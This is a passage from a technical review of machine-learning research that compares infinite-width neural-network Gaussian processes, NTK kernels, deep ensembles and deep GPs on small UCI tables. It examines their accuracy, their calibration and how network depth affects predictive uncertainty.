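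The choice of GP matters just as much. The 2018 ReLU GP beats the 2020 NNGP on six of the eight datasets, by 0.58 on Yacht and 0.23 on Concrete, although their kernels belong to the same family. If the ReLU GP replaces the NNGP in the comparison with the 2026 ensemble, each method wins on four datasets, and the GP's wins include Boston and Concrete.

The 2026 ensemble has a better NLL than either GP on Energy, Kin8nm, Power and Yacht. Both GPs are better on Naval by about three points, far more than the differences between studies. They are also ahead on Wine, even with the ordinary score of 0.92, but the ensemble's large standard error makes that lead uncertain. It is unclear which method is better on Boston and Concrete.

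Better evidence would be easy to get because the tables are small. One study could run both methods on the same 20 splits, tune them on the same validation rows, and compare them split by split. A split with difficult test rows worsens both methods' scores, so the difference between them should vary much less than either score does. The study should also include a GP whose noise variance can change from row to row, since the constant noise level is the GPs' most visible weakness in these results.

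## Which does better on small classification datasets?

Classifiers built on the NTK are slightly more accurate than single trained networks on small classification tables, and about as accurate as the best older methods. There is too little direct evidence to tell whether infinite-width GPs or deep ensembles give better class probabilities on these tables. The large accuracy studies do not score probabilities, the main calibration results come from images and synthetic data, and the one study with probability scores on UCI tables does not include a deep ensemble.

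### Accuracy on 90 datasets

Arora and colleagues computed the NTK of ReLU networks with one to five hidden layers. At each depth, they also varied how many bottom layers stay fixed during training, which gave 15 kernels. Fixing every hidden layer would give the NNGP kernel, but they always left at least one trainable, so their results cover only the NTK.

They used each kernel in a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. A penalty setting controls how heavily the SVM penalises training rows on the wrong side. With seven penalty values, there were 105 combinations of kernel and penalty to choose from. The finite networks had 512 units per layer and the same range of depths, and trained for 2,000 passes through the data. One version used the scaling that the NTK limit requires, making it the kernel's finite counterpart. The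 other used He initialization, a common default. Each version had 20 combinations of settings.

The scores for the other classifiers were copied from the 2014 comparison by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues. The best of these classifiers was the random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on resampled rows.

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Friedman rank | Datasets at 90% of best | Datasets at 95% of best | Average share of best |
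|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK SVM | 81.95% | 28.34 | 88.9% | 72.2% | 95.72% |
| Random forest | 81.56% | 33.51 | 85.6% | 67.8% | 95.25% |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM | 81.03% | 35.76 | 85.6% | 72.2% | 94.56% |
| Network, NTK scaling | 81.02% | 38.06 | 85.6% | 60.0% | 94.55% |
| Network, He initialization | 80.88% | 40.97 | 81.1% | 65.6% | 94.34% |
| Polynomial-kernel SVM | 78.21% | 38.44 | 80.0% | 62.2% | 91.29% |

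A classifier's Friedman rank is its average rank across the datasets, where rank 1 on each dataset goes to the most accurate classifier. The 2014 comparison had 179 classifiers, so an average rank of 28 is very good. But when many classifiers have similar accuracy, a tiny difference in accuracy can change a classifier's rank by dozens of places. On the Ozone dataset, the network with NTK scaling was 0.25 percentage points less accurate than the polynomial-kernel SVM and ranked 56 places lower.

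Because some datasets are much harder than others, the last three columns compare each accuracy with the best that any classifier reached on the same dataset. If the best is 80%, a classifier needs 76% to count in the 95% column.

The NTK comes first or ties for first on every measure, but its lead over the random forest is only 0.39 points, or about two rows in a dataset of median size. Without the Balance-scale dataset, where the NTK's accuracy was 98% and the random forest's was 84.1%, the lead would be about 0.24 points. At least 0.61 points of the NTK's 0.92-point lead over the Gaussian kernel come from five datasets with fewer than 200 rows each, on which it was ahead by at least 11 points. One of them, Trains, has just ten rows, so a single changed prediction moves its accuracy by about ten points.

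### Why the "mean differences" do not match

Arora and colleagues also compared the NTK with each of four classifiers, counting a win when the accuracies differed by at least 0.1 points. The "mean differences" they report are much larger than the gaps between the average accuracies.

| NTK compared with | Gap between averages | Reported "mean difference" | NTK wins | NTK losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
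| Random forest | 0.39 | 2.51 | 42 | 40 |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM | 0.92 | 2.22 | 43 | 34 |
| Network, He initialization | 1.07 | 1.96 | 50 | 27 |
| Network, NTK scaling | 0.93 | 1.54 | 52 | 25 |

The reported figures are most likely averages of the absolute differences, regardless of which method won, although the paper does not explain them. If wins counted as positive and losses as negative, the average difference across the 90 datasets would have to equal the difference between the average accuracies, and leaving out near-ties would hardly change this. The order of the figures also fits this reading. The random forest, which works very differently from the NTK, has the largest figure despite the smallest gap in average accuracy, and the NTK's finite counterpart has the smallest figure.

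If that is right, the NTK's wins over the random forest averaged about 3.1 points and its losses about 2.4, so the claim of a statistically significant lead looks doubtful. The paper uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences from smallest to largest and checks whether wins or losses have the higher ranks. With 42 wins and 40 losses, a significant result at the 5% level needs an average rank of about 51 for the wins and 32 for the losses. This could happen if most of the losses were tiny, but the averages give little sign of it. The datasets are also not fully independent, because some of them are the same table with a different column as the class.

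The kernel's lead over the finite networks is more convincing, with twice as many wins as losses. Arora and colleagues suggest that the lead comes from lower variance, since a single network's predictions depend on its random initialization and the kernel's do not.

A deep ensemble would reduce the same variance, but the study trained only single networks. In the infinite-width limit, the mean prediction of an ensemble trained on squared error is exactly NTK regression, so an ensemble of these networks may well have closed part of the 0.93-point gap. The theory does not establish this, because no such equivalence is known for an SVM. The study compares only accuracy, because an SVM outputs a score for each side of the boundary rather than a probability.

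### A faster kernel and a second set of scores

In *Random Features for the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Han, Avron and colleagues (2021) avoid the $n \times n$ kernel matrix by giving each row a list of $m$ random features $\psi(x)$ such that $\psi(x)\cdot\psi(x')$ approximates the NTK. A linear classifier can use these features directly, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows.

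The construction follows the NTK recursion one layer at a time. Applying the ReLU to random weighted sums of the previous layer's features gives new features whose inner products approximate the NNGP kernel. Applying a step function (0 or 1) to another set of random sums gives features that approximate the slope term in the same way. The recursion multiplies the slope term by the previous layer's NTK, which requires all pairwise products of the two kernels' features. If each kernel started with 100 features, there would be 10,000 after one layer and a million after the next. To prevent this growth, the method gives each product a random sign and sums the products into a fixed number of buckets, which preserves inner products on average.

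On the same 90 datasets, 10 to 200 random features per row gave an average accuracy of 81.84%, compared with 82.24% for the exact NTK. The time saved matters more on large tables. On Protein Structure, which has 39,617 training rows, random features cut the time for kernel regression from 243 seconds to 14, with almost the same squared error.

Han and colleagues also ran the competing classifiers themselves instead of copying scores. The Gaussian kernel reached 81.79%, so the NTK led it by 0.45 points, half the lead Arora and colleagues found. The networks, with widths from 64 to 2,048 units, averaged 81.10%.

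Their random forest averaged 77.46%, four points below the score from 2014. The percentages of datasets in its row fit 87 datasets rather than 90, so three results may be missing. Even if the average counted those three as zero, the forest's accuracy on the other 87 would be about 80.1%. Changing the random forest's implementation therefore mattered far more than switching from a random forest to the NTK in the 2019 study. Neither study includes tabular foundation models, which came later.

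The 95% intervals in the 2021 results are about three points either way, mostly because the datasets differ in difficulty. This makes them too wide for judging whether one method beats another on the same datasets. That comparison requires the spread of the differences between the two methods' scores on each dataset.

A third comparison gives the NTK a much larger advantage, but its networks look badly trained. *Weighted Neural Tangent Kernel* (Tan, Wu and Huang, 2021) tested a five-layer NTK against networks with 1,024 units per layer on ten UCI datasets. The NTK won on nine, by 69.2% to 28.5% on Tissue and by 49.1% to 15.9% on Tumor. In the 2019 study, the two methods were within five points of each other on every dataset. The NTK's settings were also fixed, and it lost by 20 points on Credit. Learning a separate weight for each layer's part of the NTK raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points on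 every dataset, so the standard NTK may not be the best kernel of its kind for small tables.

### Calibration on images

The best evidence on the calibration of NNGP classifiers is the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, in which the fully connected NNGP had an ECE of 0.072 and its finite counterpart 0.209. The proper scores agree. Adlam and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.629 for the GP and 0.711 for the network, and NLLs that work out to 1.40 and 1.74 per test image. (Guessing all ten classes equally gives 2.30.)

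The gap in calibration was wider for convolutional networks, which process images in local patches. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.031 for the GP and 0.283 for the network. When heavy artificial fog cut the accuracy of the fully connected GP and network to about 25%, their ECEs were 0.057 and 0.279. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the GP's average confidence was 34% and the network's was 54%.

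These comparisons are all with single networks, but Adlam and colleagues made two others that involve ensembles. In one, they treated the labels as numbers and compared the resulting GPs with published scores on corrupted images, where deep ensembles had been the best method. Under severe corruption, the convolutional NNGP had better Brier scores and ECEs than all the published methods. The fully connected NNGP, the version that suits tabular data, performed about as well as a squared exponential GP.

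The other comparison is closer to tabular data. A large network pretrained on other photographs turned each CIFAR-10 image into a row of numbers, and the methods learned to classify these rows. The scores below are medians over many kinds and strengths of image corruption.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 81.2% | 0.154 | 0.331 | 1.411 |
| Ensemble with dropout and temperature scaling | 81.3% | 0.028 | 0.265 | 0.569 |
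| NNGP, 1,000 training images | 75.8% | 0.062 | 0.346 | 0.746 |
| NNGP, full training set | 81.3% | 0.025 | 0.271 | 0.586 |

The plain ensemble was badly overconfident, and an NNGP trained on only 1,000 images had a much better NLL. But with dropout and temperature scaling (dividing the network's outputs by a constant fitted on validation data), the ensemble did as well as the full NNGP. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage because its members shared the same pretrained features and differed only in their last few layers. Networks trained separately from scratch would probably disagree more.

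### Class probabilities on UCI tables

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, score class probabilities on UCI tables. They train one finite network, linearise it around its trained weights, and put a Gaussian prior with the same variance on every weight. This gives a GP whose kernel is the trained network's tangent kernel multiplied by that variance. Unlike the infinite-width NTK, this kernel has adapted to the data. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior keeps the trained network's output as its mean and adds a variance. Averaging the class probabilities over this Gaussian makes them less extreme. In a two-class problem, an output of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, and a standard deviation of 2 around that output lowers the probability to about 78%.

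Immer and colleagues evaluated networks with two hidden layers of 50 tanh units on ten random splits, with 70% of the rows for training and 15% each for validation and testing. The "refined" version refits the approximate posterior after linearising the network. All scores are test NLLs.

| Dataset | Single network | Linearised network | Linearised, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
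| Cancer | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ionosphere | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Glass | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Vehicle | 0.420 | 0.428 | 0.402 |
| Waveform | 0.335 | 0.339 | 0.335 |
| Digits | 0.094 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| Satellite | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.227 |

The linearised network beats the single network on three datasets and loses on five. Its two clear gains are on Glass and Ionosphere, which have only 214 and 351 rows, where epistemic uncertainty should matter most. Its one large loss is on Digits, where the geometric mean probability of the correct class was 78%, compared with 91% for the single network. This is probably because the single network was usually right, so the extra uncertainty only lowered the probability of correct predictions. Refining the posterior recovers some of that loss but loses the gains on Glass and Ionosphere.

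Immer and colleagues call the refined version the best method overall, but it beat the single network on two of the eight datasets, tied on three and lost on three. The linearised network did best against a BNN that uses the same approximate posterior without linearising its predictions, beating it on all eight datasets.

These results give some reason to doubt that the large calibration gains on images carry over to tabular data, where a single small network was already hard to beat. They do not show how an infinite-width GP or a deep ensemble would have scored.

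### A test with known probabilities

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compares six methods, including an ensemble of ReLU networks and a GP with a squared exponential kernel, on two generated datasets. The true class probabilities are known for these datasets, as they never are for real tables. Each dataset has two input columns and two overlapping classes, and the probability of a class depends only on the distance from the origin. The training sets range from 250 to 10,000 rows.

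Within the range of the training data, all six were fairly well calibrated, and their ranking changed with the dataset and the score. The GP did relatively well on one dataset and poorly on the other. Grefsrud and colleagues selected the networks with a validation set of 5,000 rows, which someone with only a 250-row table would not have, so the tests with the smallest training sets are less realistic than they look.

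The methods differed sharply far from the training data. Most training rows lie within about 30 units of the origin, and the distant test points were 700 to 1,000 units away. At those points, the GP gave both classes a probability of about 50%, with high uncertainty. The ensemble almost always gave the second class a probability near 100%, with almost no disagreement among its members. The ensemble was right on one dataset, where the formulas that generated the data make the second class almost certain at that distance, but wrong on the other, where they make the first class almost certain.

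The GP's predictions return to 50% far from the training data because of its kernel, and with a network kernel they might not. Every function drawn from a ReLU NNGP without biases grows in proportion to distance from the origin in any given direction, so at large distances each function gives one class a probability near 100%. The GP's predicted probability for a class then approaches the posterior probability that the function predicts that class in that direction. This is 84% if the function's posterior mean is one standard deviation above zero. A ReLU NNGP would therefore return to 50% only in directions where the data don't indicate which class is more likely. An ensemble of ReLU networks behaves similarly, but its probability approaches the share of members that predict the class.

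## How does depth change accuracy and error bars?

In an infinitely wide ReLU network, adding layers pushes the prior correlation between different inputs towards 1, which narrows the error bars unless other settings compensate. With tanh or erf units, extra layers can raise or lower the correlation, depending on the weight and bias variances. The effect on accuracy varies. Depth also makes the prior less Gaussian in finite BNNs and in deep GPs, which feed the output of one GP into the next. One controlled experiment suggests that a less Gaussian prior helps on small tables, though its baseline was weak. The effect of depth on trained deep ensembles is largely unknown, because none of the ensemble studies described so far varied only the number of layers.

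### Repeating the ReLU step

The earlier example of a ReLU network with a weight variance of 2 and no biases extends to more layers. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a correlation of 0, which becomes $1/\pi \approx 0.32$ after one hidden layer. Applying the same formula to each layer's correlation $c$ gives the correlation after the next layer, and the variance at each input stays at 1. At each depth, a noise-free observation at $(1,0)$ leaves a variance of $1-c^2$ at $(0,1)$. The last column gives the variance among members of an infinitely wide deep ensemble trained on the same observation, calculated with the NTK for each depth.

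| Hidden layers | Prior correlation | Variance left, NNGP | Variance left, wide ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The NNGP's error bar shrinks with depth even though the data stay the same. Most functions drawn from the 16-layer prior are nearly constant, so the value at one input almost determines the value at the other. If the observed value is 1, the predicted mean at the other input also rises, from 0.32 with one layer to 0.93 with 16.

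The ensemble and the NNGP posterior are nearly the same with one layer but differ greatly with 16. At 16 layers, the NTK's correlation between the two inputs is only 0.31, so training on one row corrects the starting function at the other input much less than Bayes' rule would. This difference may not persist on a full table. For $n$ distinct training rows of equal norm, the ensemble's variance tends to $(3/(n+3))^2$ as depth grows, which is 0.56 for one row but about 0.0001 for the 277 training rows of Yacht.

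Depth also makes it harder to tell similar pairs of inputs from dissimilar ones:

| Correlation of the inputs | After 1 layer | After 4 layers | After 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

With one layer, the gap between the correlation and 1 is 4.7 times as large for the unrelated pair as for the most similar pair, but with 16 layers it is only 1.8 times as large. As depth goes to infinity, every pair of distinct inputs has the same correlation, so the GP can do little better than predict the average training target for every new row.

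### What rescaling can repair

A 16-layer kernel is close to a constant plus a small part that depends on the inputs, so each function drawn from the GP is roughly a random constant plus small variations that ordinary noise can hide. Suppose the targets at the two orthogonal inputs are 1 and −1, with a noise variance of 0.1. The one-layer GP predicts 0.87 and −0.87, but the 16-layer GP predicts only 0.41 and −0.41 because it treats more of the difference between the targets as noise.

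Multiplying the 16-layer kernel by 9.7 brings the predictions back to 0.87 and −0.87. Dividing the noise variance by 9.7 does the same, because the mean depends only on the ratio of signal to noise. The two changes affect the error bars differently. With the larger kernel, one noise-free observation leaves a variance of 1.32 at the other input, compared with 0.90 for the one-layer network. Depth can therefore narrow or widen a GP's error bars, depending on how the modeler sets the scale.

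Fitting the kernel's scale and the noise by marginal likelihood makes these adjustments automatically. But rescaling cannot restore the lost contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs of inputs, since it multiplies all differences by the same factor.

Adlam and colleagues did not include a separate scale for the kernel in their search on the UCI regression tables, although they did add one, between 0.01 and 100, for their softmax classifiers. For a typical standardised row, a 16-layer ReLU network without biases has a prior variance of 262,144 if every layer's weight variance is 4, and 0.000015 if it is 1. Rescaled targets have a variance of 1, so neither network was likely to produce sensible error bars. They tried 1, 4 and 16 hidden layers on the UCI tables, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives the scores by depth or the depths that the search selected, so their results don't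 show whether a deeper NNGP does better on those tables.

### Order and chaos

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, explain why correlations rise with depth in some networks and fall in others. They follow two inputs through a wide random network with tanh units. The variance at each input settles at some value $q$, typically within about four layers. The correlation takes about 20 layers to settle, and where it ends up depends on

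$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q}\,z)^2\big],$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable and $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function. If two inputs are already very similar, each layer multiplies the gap between their correlation and 1 by $\chi$.

When $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and all inputs end up with a correlation of 1 because the biases they share outweigh the differences between them. When $\chi$ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. Nearby inputs separate, and their correlation settles below 1, or at zero if the weights are large enough. The boundary, $\chi = 1$, is called the edge of chaos. Poole and colleagues simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer, and the results closely matched the theory.

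*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) shows that correlations approach their final value exponentially with depth. In the ordered phase, the characteristic depth scale is $-1/\log\chi$ layers. For $\chi = 0.9$, the scale is 9.5 layers, and about 19% of a small initial gap from the final value remains after 16 layers. For $\chi = 0.5$, the scale is 1.4 layers, and only 0.0015% of the gap remains after 16 layers. At the edge of chaos, the scale is infinite, and the gap closes much more slowly than exponentially.

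In the ordered phase, a GP's functions are almost constant, so without rescaling, a few observations shrink the error bars everywhere. In the chaotic phase, the target in one row carries almost no information about any other row, so the error bars stay near their prior width except very close to the training rows.

The settings that Adlam and colleagues tried for erf networks include both the ordered and chaotic phases. A weight variance of 1 and a bias variance of 1 give $\chi \approx 0.48$, well inside the ordered phase. A weight variance of 4 without biases gives $\chi \approx 1.5$, in the chaotic phase. With these settings, 16 layers reduce a correlation of 0.5 between two inputs to about 0.04, so a noise-free observation at one input removes only about 0.2% of the prior variance at the other. A search that includes 16-layer networks can therefore reject them because their weight and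 bias variances are poorly matched, even if a deep network with better settings would have done well.

ReLU networks are a special case because their correlations tend to 1 with depth for every choice of weight and bias variance, as Lee and colleagues note in the 2017 paper that introduced the NNGP. The phases differ in the size of the kernel, which tends to a finite positive value in one phase and to zero or infinity in the other. For the ReLU, $\chi$ is half the weight variance, so the example above, with a weight variance of 2, lies on the boundary.

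### The best depth for an NNGP

Lee and colleagues tested how depth affects accuracy on two image datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). For each training set size, they chose the depth and the weight and bias variances that did best on a validation set. These are the numbers of hidden layers they chose:

| Training images | Digits, ReLU | Digits, tanh | Photographs, ReLU | Photographs, tanh |
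|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 10 |
| 500 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 50,000 (digits), 45,000 (photographs) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

On the digits, the best depth falls steadily from 100 layers to one as the training set grows. The photographs show no clear pattern. Lee and colleagues publish only the best depth for each training-set size, so its advantage over shallower kernels could be tiny, and the results don't establish that small datasets need deep kernels. With 100 training digits, the 100-layer ReLU GP classified 77.4% of the test images correctly, and a trained network with two hidden layers classified 77.9%.

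A nearly constant kernel can give useful predictions if the noise is small enough relative to the kernel's remaining variation, as the success of a 100-layer kernel shows. That kernel's weight variance was 1.79 and its bias variance was 0.83, which puts it in the ordered phase with $\chi \approx 0.9$. After 100 layers, even two orthogonal inputs have a correlation within about a millionth of 1. The GP could still distinguish inputs because its default noise variance was only $10^{-10}$. With a noise variance of 0.01, its predictions would have been nearly the same for every image.

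Lee and colleagues found that accuracy across their grid of weight and bias variances was highest near the boundary between the phases. The GPs did poorly far from the boundary, and accuracy dropped off faster for deeper kernels. Lee and colleagues explain that the information about the data lies in the difference between the kernel and its infinitely deep limit, and that with enough depth this difference becomes too small for the computer's arithmetic.

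These experiments don't show how depth affects the quality of error bars. Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation between predicted and actual squared error, but they report it only for a network with three hidden layers. Images also differ greatly from a table of 13 housing variables, so the best depths in these experiments are a poor guide to the best depths for UCI data.

### Deep GPs have heavier tails

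Unlike an infinitely wide network of a given depth, a deep GP has no single fixed kernel. In a two-layer deep GP $f_2(f_1(x))$, the random function $f_1$ maps the inputs to new positions, and $f_2$, a draw from a GP, is evaluated there. Given $f_1$, the outputs are jointly Gaussian with kernel $k_2(f_1(x), f_1(x'))$. Because $f_1$ is random, the prior over the outputs is a mixture of Gaussians with different kernels.

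For example, suppose each output has a variance of 1, and $f_1$ is equally likely to move two inputs close together, which gives their outputs a correlation of 0.95, or far apart, which gives a correlation of 0.05. An ordinary GP with the same covariance has a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two. Under both priors, the difference between the two outputs has a variance of 1. But a difference of more than 3 has a probability of 1.5% under the deep GP and 0.27% under the ordinary GP, and the deep GP's density at a difference of zero is almost twice as high. The deep GP's functions are therefore flat more often than the ordinary GP's, and they also jump more often.

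Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, prove that a deep GP's prior has at least as high a density at zero as a Gaussian with the same covariance, and that its fourth and higher even moments are at least as large. They also argue that each further layer sharpens the peak and fattens the tails.

This affects the error bars because the observed targets now carry information about the kernel. In the example, a noise-free difference of 3 between the outputs makes it practically certain that $f_1$ moved the inputs apart. A difference of 0.1 raises the probability that it moved them closer together to about 81%. Unlike an ordinary GP, a deep GP can therefore have wider error bars where the targets change quickly and narrower ones where they barely change.

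The same reasoning applies to finite BNNs, because the hidden values of a finite layer also give the next layer a random kernel. In a random ReLU network with 50 units per layer, a weight variance of 2 and no biases, each hidden layer multiplies the variance of the next layer's sums by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/50 = 0.1$. These factors accumulate across layers, so the output's variance typically varies by a factor of about 1.4 with one hidden layer and 3.5 with 16. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) describes this accumulation as a random walk in the logarithm of the signal's length. It also finds that the edge of chaos in finite networks lies at a larger weight variance than the infinite-width theory predicts.

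### How deep GPs collapse

Too many layers can also ruin a deep GP. Duvenaud and colleagues identified the problem in 2014 by studying the Jacobian, the matrix of the function's slopes with respect to its inputs. A deep GP's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians. According to *Characterizing Deep Gaussian Processes via Nonlinear Recurrence Systems* (2020), they found that the function loses most of its degrees of freedom in the deep layers, so it responds to changes along fewer and fewer input directions.

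The simplest case has one input, one unit per layer and squared exponential kernels with a length-scale and variance of 1. The slope of the composed function at any point is a product of independent standard normal variables, one per layer. Its mean square is 1 at every depth, but its typical size (the geometric mean) is multiplied by 0.53 with each added layer. With ten layers, the typical slope is about 0.002 and rare steep jumps keep the mean square at 1, so the prior suits step functions but few real tabular datasets.

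*How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* (2017) gives a condition under which all inputs end up with the same output. If each layer has $m$ units with variance $\sigma^2$ and length-scale $w$, the expected squared distance between the outputs at two inputs is at most a constant times $(m\sigma^2/w^2)^n$ after $n$ layers, so it goes to zero as $n$ grows whenever $m\sigma^2 < w^2$. This collapse is more likely with longer length-scales and fewer units.

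One remedy is to connect the original inputs to every layer, so that later layers still receive the information that earlier ones lost. *Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) proves that, with these connections, the outputs at two different inputs keep separating in later layers, however many layers there are.

As a different remedy, Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017) give each inner layer a linear mean function instead of a zero mean in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*. If a layer has as many outputs as inputs, its mean copies the inputs, and the GP adds a random correction. *Thin and Deep Gaussian Processes* (2023) plots prior covariance matrices for both choices. With a zero mean, all points become highly correlated as layers are added, and the linear mean prevents this.

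Some finite networks fail in the opposite way. *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* (2022) fitted GP kernels to groups of 50 random networks with 128 units per layer. ReLU networks with 256 layers and sine networks with 512 layers varied so quickly with the input that the fitted length-scales were very short. Researchers use far shallower networks on small tables.

### Deep GP scores by depth

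Adding a layer usually changes both the covariance and the shape of the prior. To isolate the effect of shape, Pleiss and Cunningham compared GPs with one, two and three layers on six UCI datasets, giving them all the same prior mean and covariance. The one-layer model is an ordinary GP. They used at most 1,000 training rows and sampled from the posteriors by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which avoids the cruder approximations common with deep GPs. The scores are test log-likelihoods, so higher is better.

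| Dataset | Training rows | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | Gain from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 231 | −0.532 | −0.520 | −0.482 | 0.050 |
| Boston | 378 | −0.890 | −0.684 | −0.609 | 0.281 |
| Energy | 576 | −0.477 | −0.434 | −0.383 | 0.094 |
| Concrete | 772 | −0.663 | −0.573 | −0.620 | 0.043 |
| Power | 1,000 | −0.249 | −0.260 | −0.251 | −0.002 |
| PolTele | 1,000 | −0.476 | −0.381 | −0.318 | 0.158 |

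The three-layer model did better than the one-layer model on five of the six datasets and about the same on the sixth, Power. On Boston, the density it assigned to the true price was about 1.3 times as high, on a geometric average. On Concrete, two layers did best. The comparison favours the ordinary GP, because Pleiss and Cunningham chose the hyperparameters that maximised its marginal likelihood and reused them for the deeper models.

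The gains are still hard to interpret. The table has no standard errors, and differences of 0.05 on a dataset as small as Yacht could easily be due to chance. It also has no RMSEs, so it is unclear whether depth improved the predictions or only the error bars.

A bigger problem is that the baseline seems to fit poorly. The targets must have been rescaled, because a score of −0.890 on Boston in the original units would imply typical errors of about $600, far smaller than any method achieves. If the rescaled targets have a variance of 1, as is usual, the one-layer score on Energy corresponds to a typical spread of about 39% of the target's standard deviation, and the three-layer score to about 35%. The GPs in the 2020 comparison had errors of only 5% or 6% on that dataset. An ordinary GP with better hyperparameters would probably have beaten all three models on Energy, so the table may partly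 measure how well depth compensates for a poor fit.

Salimbeni and Deisenroth let each model learn its own hyperparameters. Exact inference is impossible in a deep GP, so they summarise each layer by its values at a limited number of "inducing" points. They then preserve the dependence between layers by drawing a sample from the first layer, passing it through the second, and so on. Earlier methods treated the layers as independent, and Salimbeni and Deisenroth found that fitting a model with one of these methods effectively switched layers off.

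On Boston, Salimbeni and Deisenroth's test log-likelihoods for two to five layers were all between −2.47 and −2.49. More layers did help on HIGGS, a very large classification dataset from particle physics, where the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.830 with two layers to 0.846 with five. This area is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Salimbeni and Deisenroth conclude that extra layers do not cause overfitting even on small datasets, and the Boston scores support that.

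But the Boston scores are no reason to add layers either. With the linear mean function, an unneeded layer can pass its inputs on almost unchanged, and we would expect a flat score if the extra layers did this. The larger gain that Pleiss and Cunningham report on the same dataset may come from their different prior, more exact inference or weaker baseline.

### Depth in a trained ensemble

Depth can also prevent the members of a deep ensemble from training properly. Schoenholz and colleagues found that each layer multiplies the average squared gradient by about $\chi$ during backpropagation, so in a deep network gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues also trained networks of many depths on the digits and CIFAR-10, and training succeeded only when the depth was not much larger than the depth scale for correlations.

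He initialization sets the weight variance to 2 and the biases to zero, which puts a ReLU network at the edge of chaos. Dropout removes that edge because it switches off different units for each input, so even two identical inputs become different and their correlation cannot stay at 1. Schoenholz and colleagues show that any amount of dropout makes the depth scale finite, which limits how deep a trainable network can be.

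This matters little for the one or two hidden layers usually used on the UCI tables. The 2016 ensembles had one hidden layer and those that Thompson and colleagues trained in 2026 had two, but the training also differed, so the published scores do not isolate the effect of depth. It would be useful to train ensembles with one, two and four hidden layers on the same splits, tune each depth separately, and report RMSE and NLL. The members' disagreement should also be measured separately from their predicted noise, because learned noise could hide a change in disagreement.

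### Letting depth go to infinity

All the GP limits so far come from increasing width. Zhang, Wang and Fan (2021), in *Neural Network Gaussian Processes by Increasing Depth*, keep the width fixed and increase the number of layers instead. Shortcut connections carry the values of regularly spaced layers to the output, which sums them and divides by the square root of the number of units involved. If the weights are small enough, widely separated layers are almost independent, so the sum becomes Gaussian as depth grows, by a central limit theorem for weakly dependent variables.

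The condition on the weights appears to be too strong for the limit to be useful. It requires every layer to shrink the distance between any two inputs by at least a fixed proportion. The differences between their hidden values therefore add up to a finite total over all layers, which goes to zero when divided by the growing square root. The limiting function would then have the same value at every input. This is hard to reconcile with another theorem in the paper, which bounds the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue away from zero. A test by Zhang and colleagues fits the argument, since the kernel distinguished less well between inputs when they tripled the spacing between the shortcuts.

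Zhang and colleagues compared a 200-layer network with a one-layer network of 200 units, estimating each kernel from 200 random initializations. With 1,000 training images, the deep network's kernel reached 34.5% accuracy on pictures of clothing and the wide network's reached 34.2%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 16.6% and 18.7%, about half what Lee and colleagues' GPs achieved with the same number of images. They did not evaluate the error bars or test on tabular data.

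## Does a finite Bayesian network do better than its infinite-width limit?

Unlike its infinite-width limit, a finite BNN can adapt its hidden features to the data. In one controlled experiment on six small tabular datasets, narrow models predicted better than their limiting GPs, but those GPs probably fitted poorly. BNNs sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo have had better predictive densities than deep ensembles of the same networks. Scores from separate studies suggest that these BNNs may also beat the NNGP on two datasets. Some priors preserve part of the ability to adapt features at infinite width, but the published gains from them are hard to separate from differences in tuning.

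### What infinite width removes

Pleiss and Cunningham recall that Neal, who first derived the GP limit, called it "disappointing" because infinite networks have no hidden units that represent hidden features. The NNGP kernel follows from the architecture and a few settings, so it gives two houses the same similarity whether the targets are prices or crime rates. In a finite network, the hidden layer also has a posterior, so features that help explain the targets become more probable.

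Write $h$ for the function that the hidden layers compute. For a given $h$, the network's output is a GP with a kernel $k_h$. With Gaussian noise, the posterior mean of the whole model is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_*)\mid\mathbf{y}] = \mathbb{E}_{h\mid\mathbf{y}}\Big[\mathbf{k}_h(x_*)^\top (K_h+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}\Big].$$

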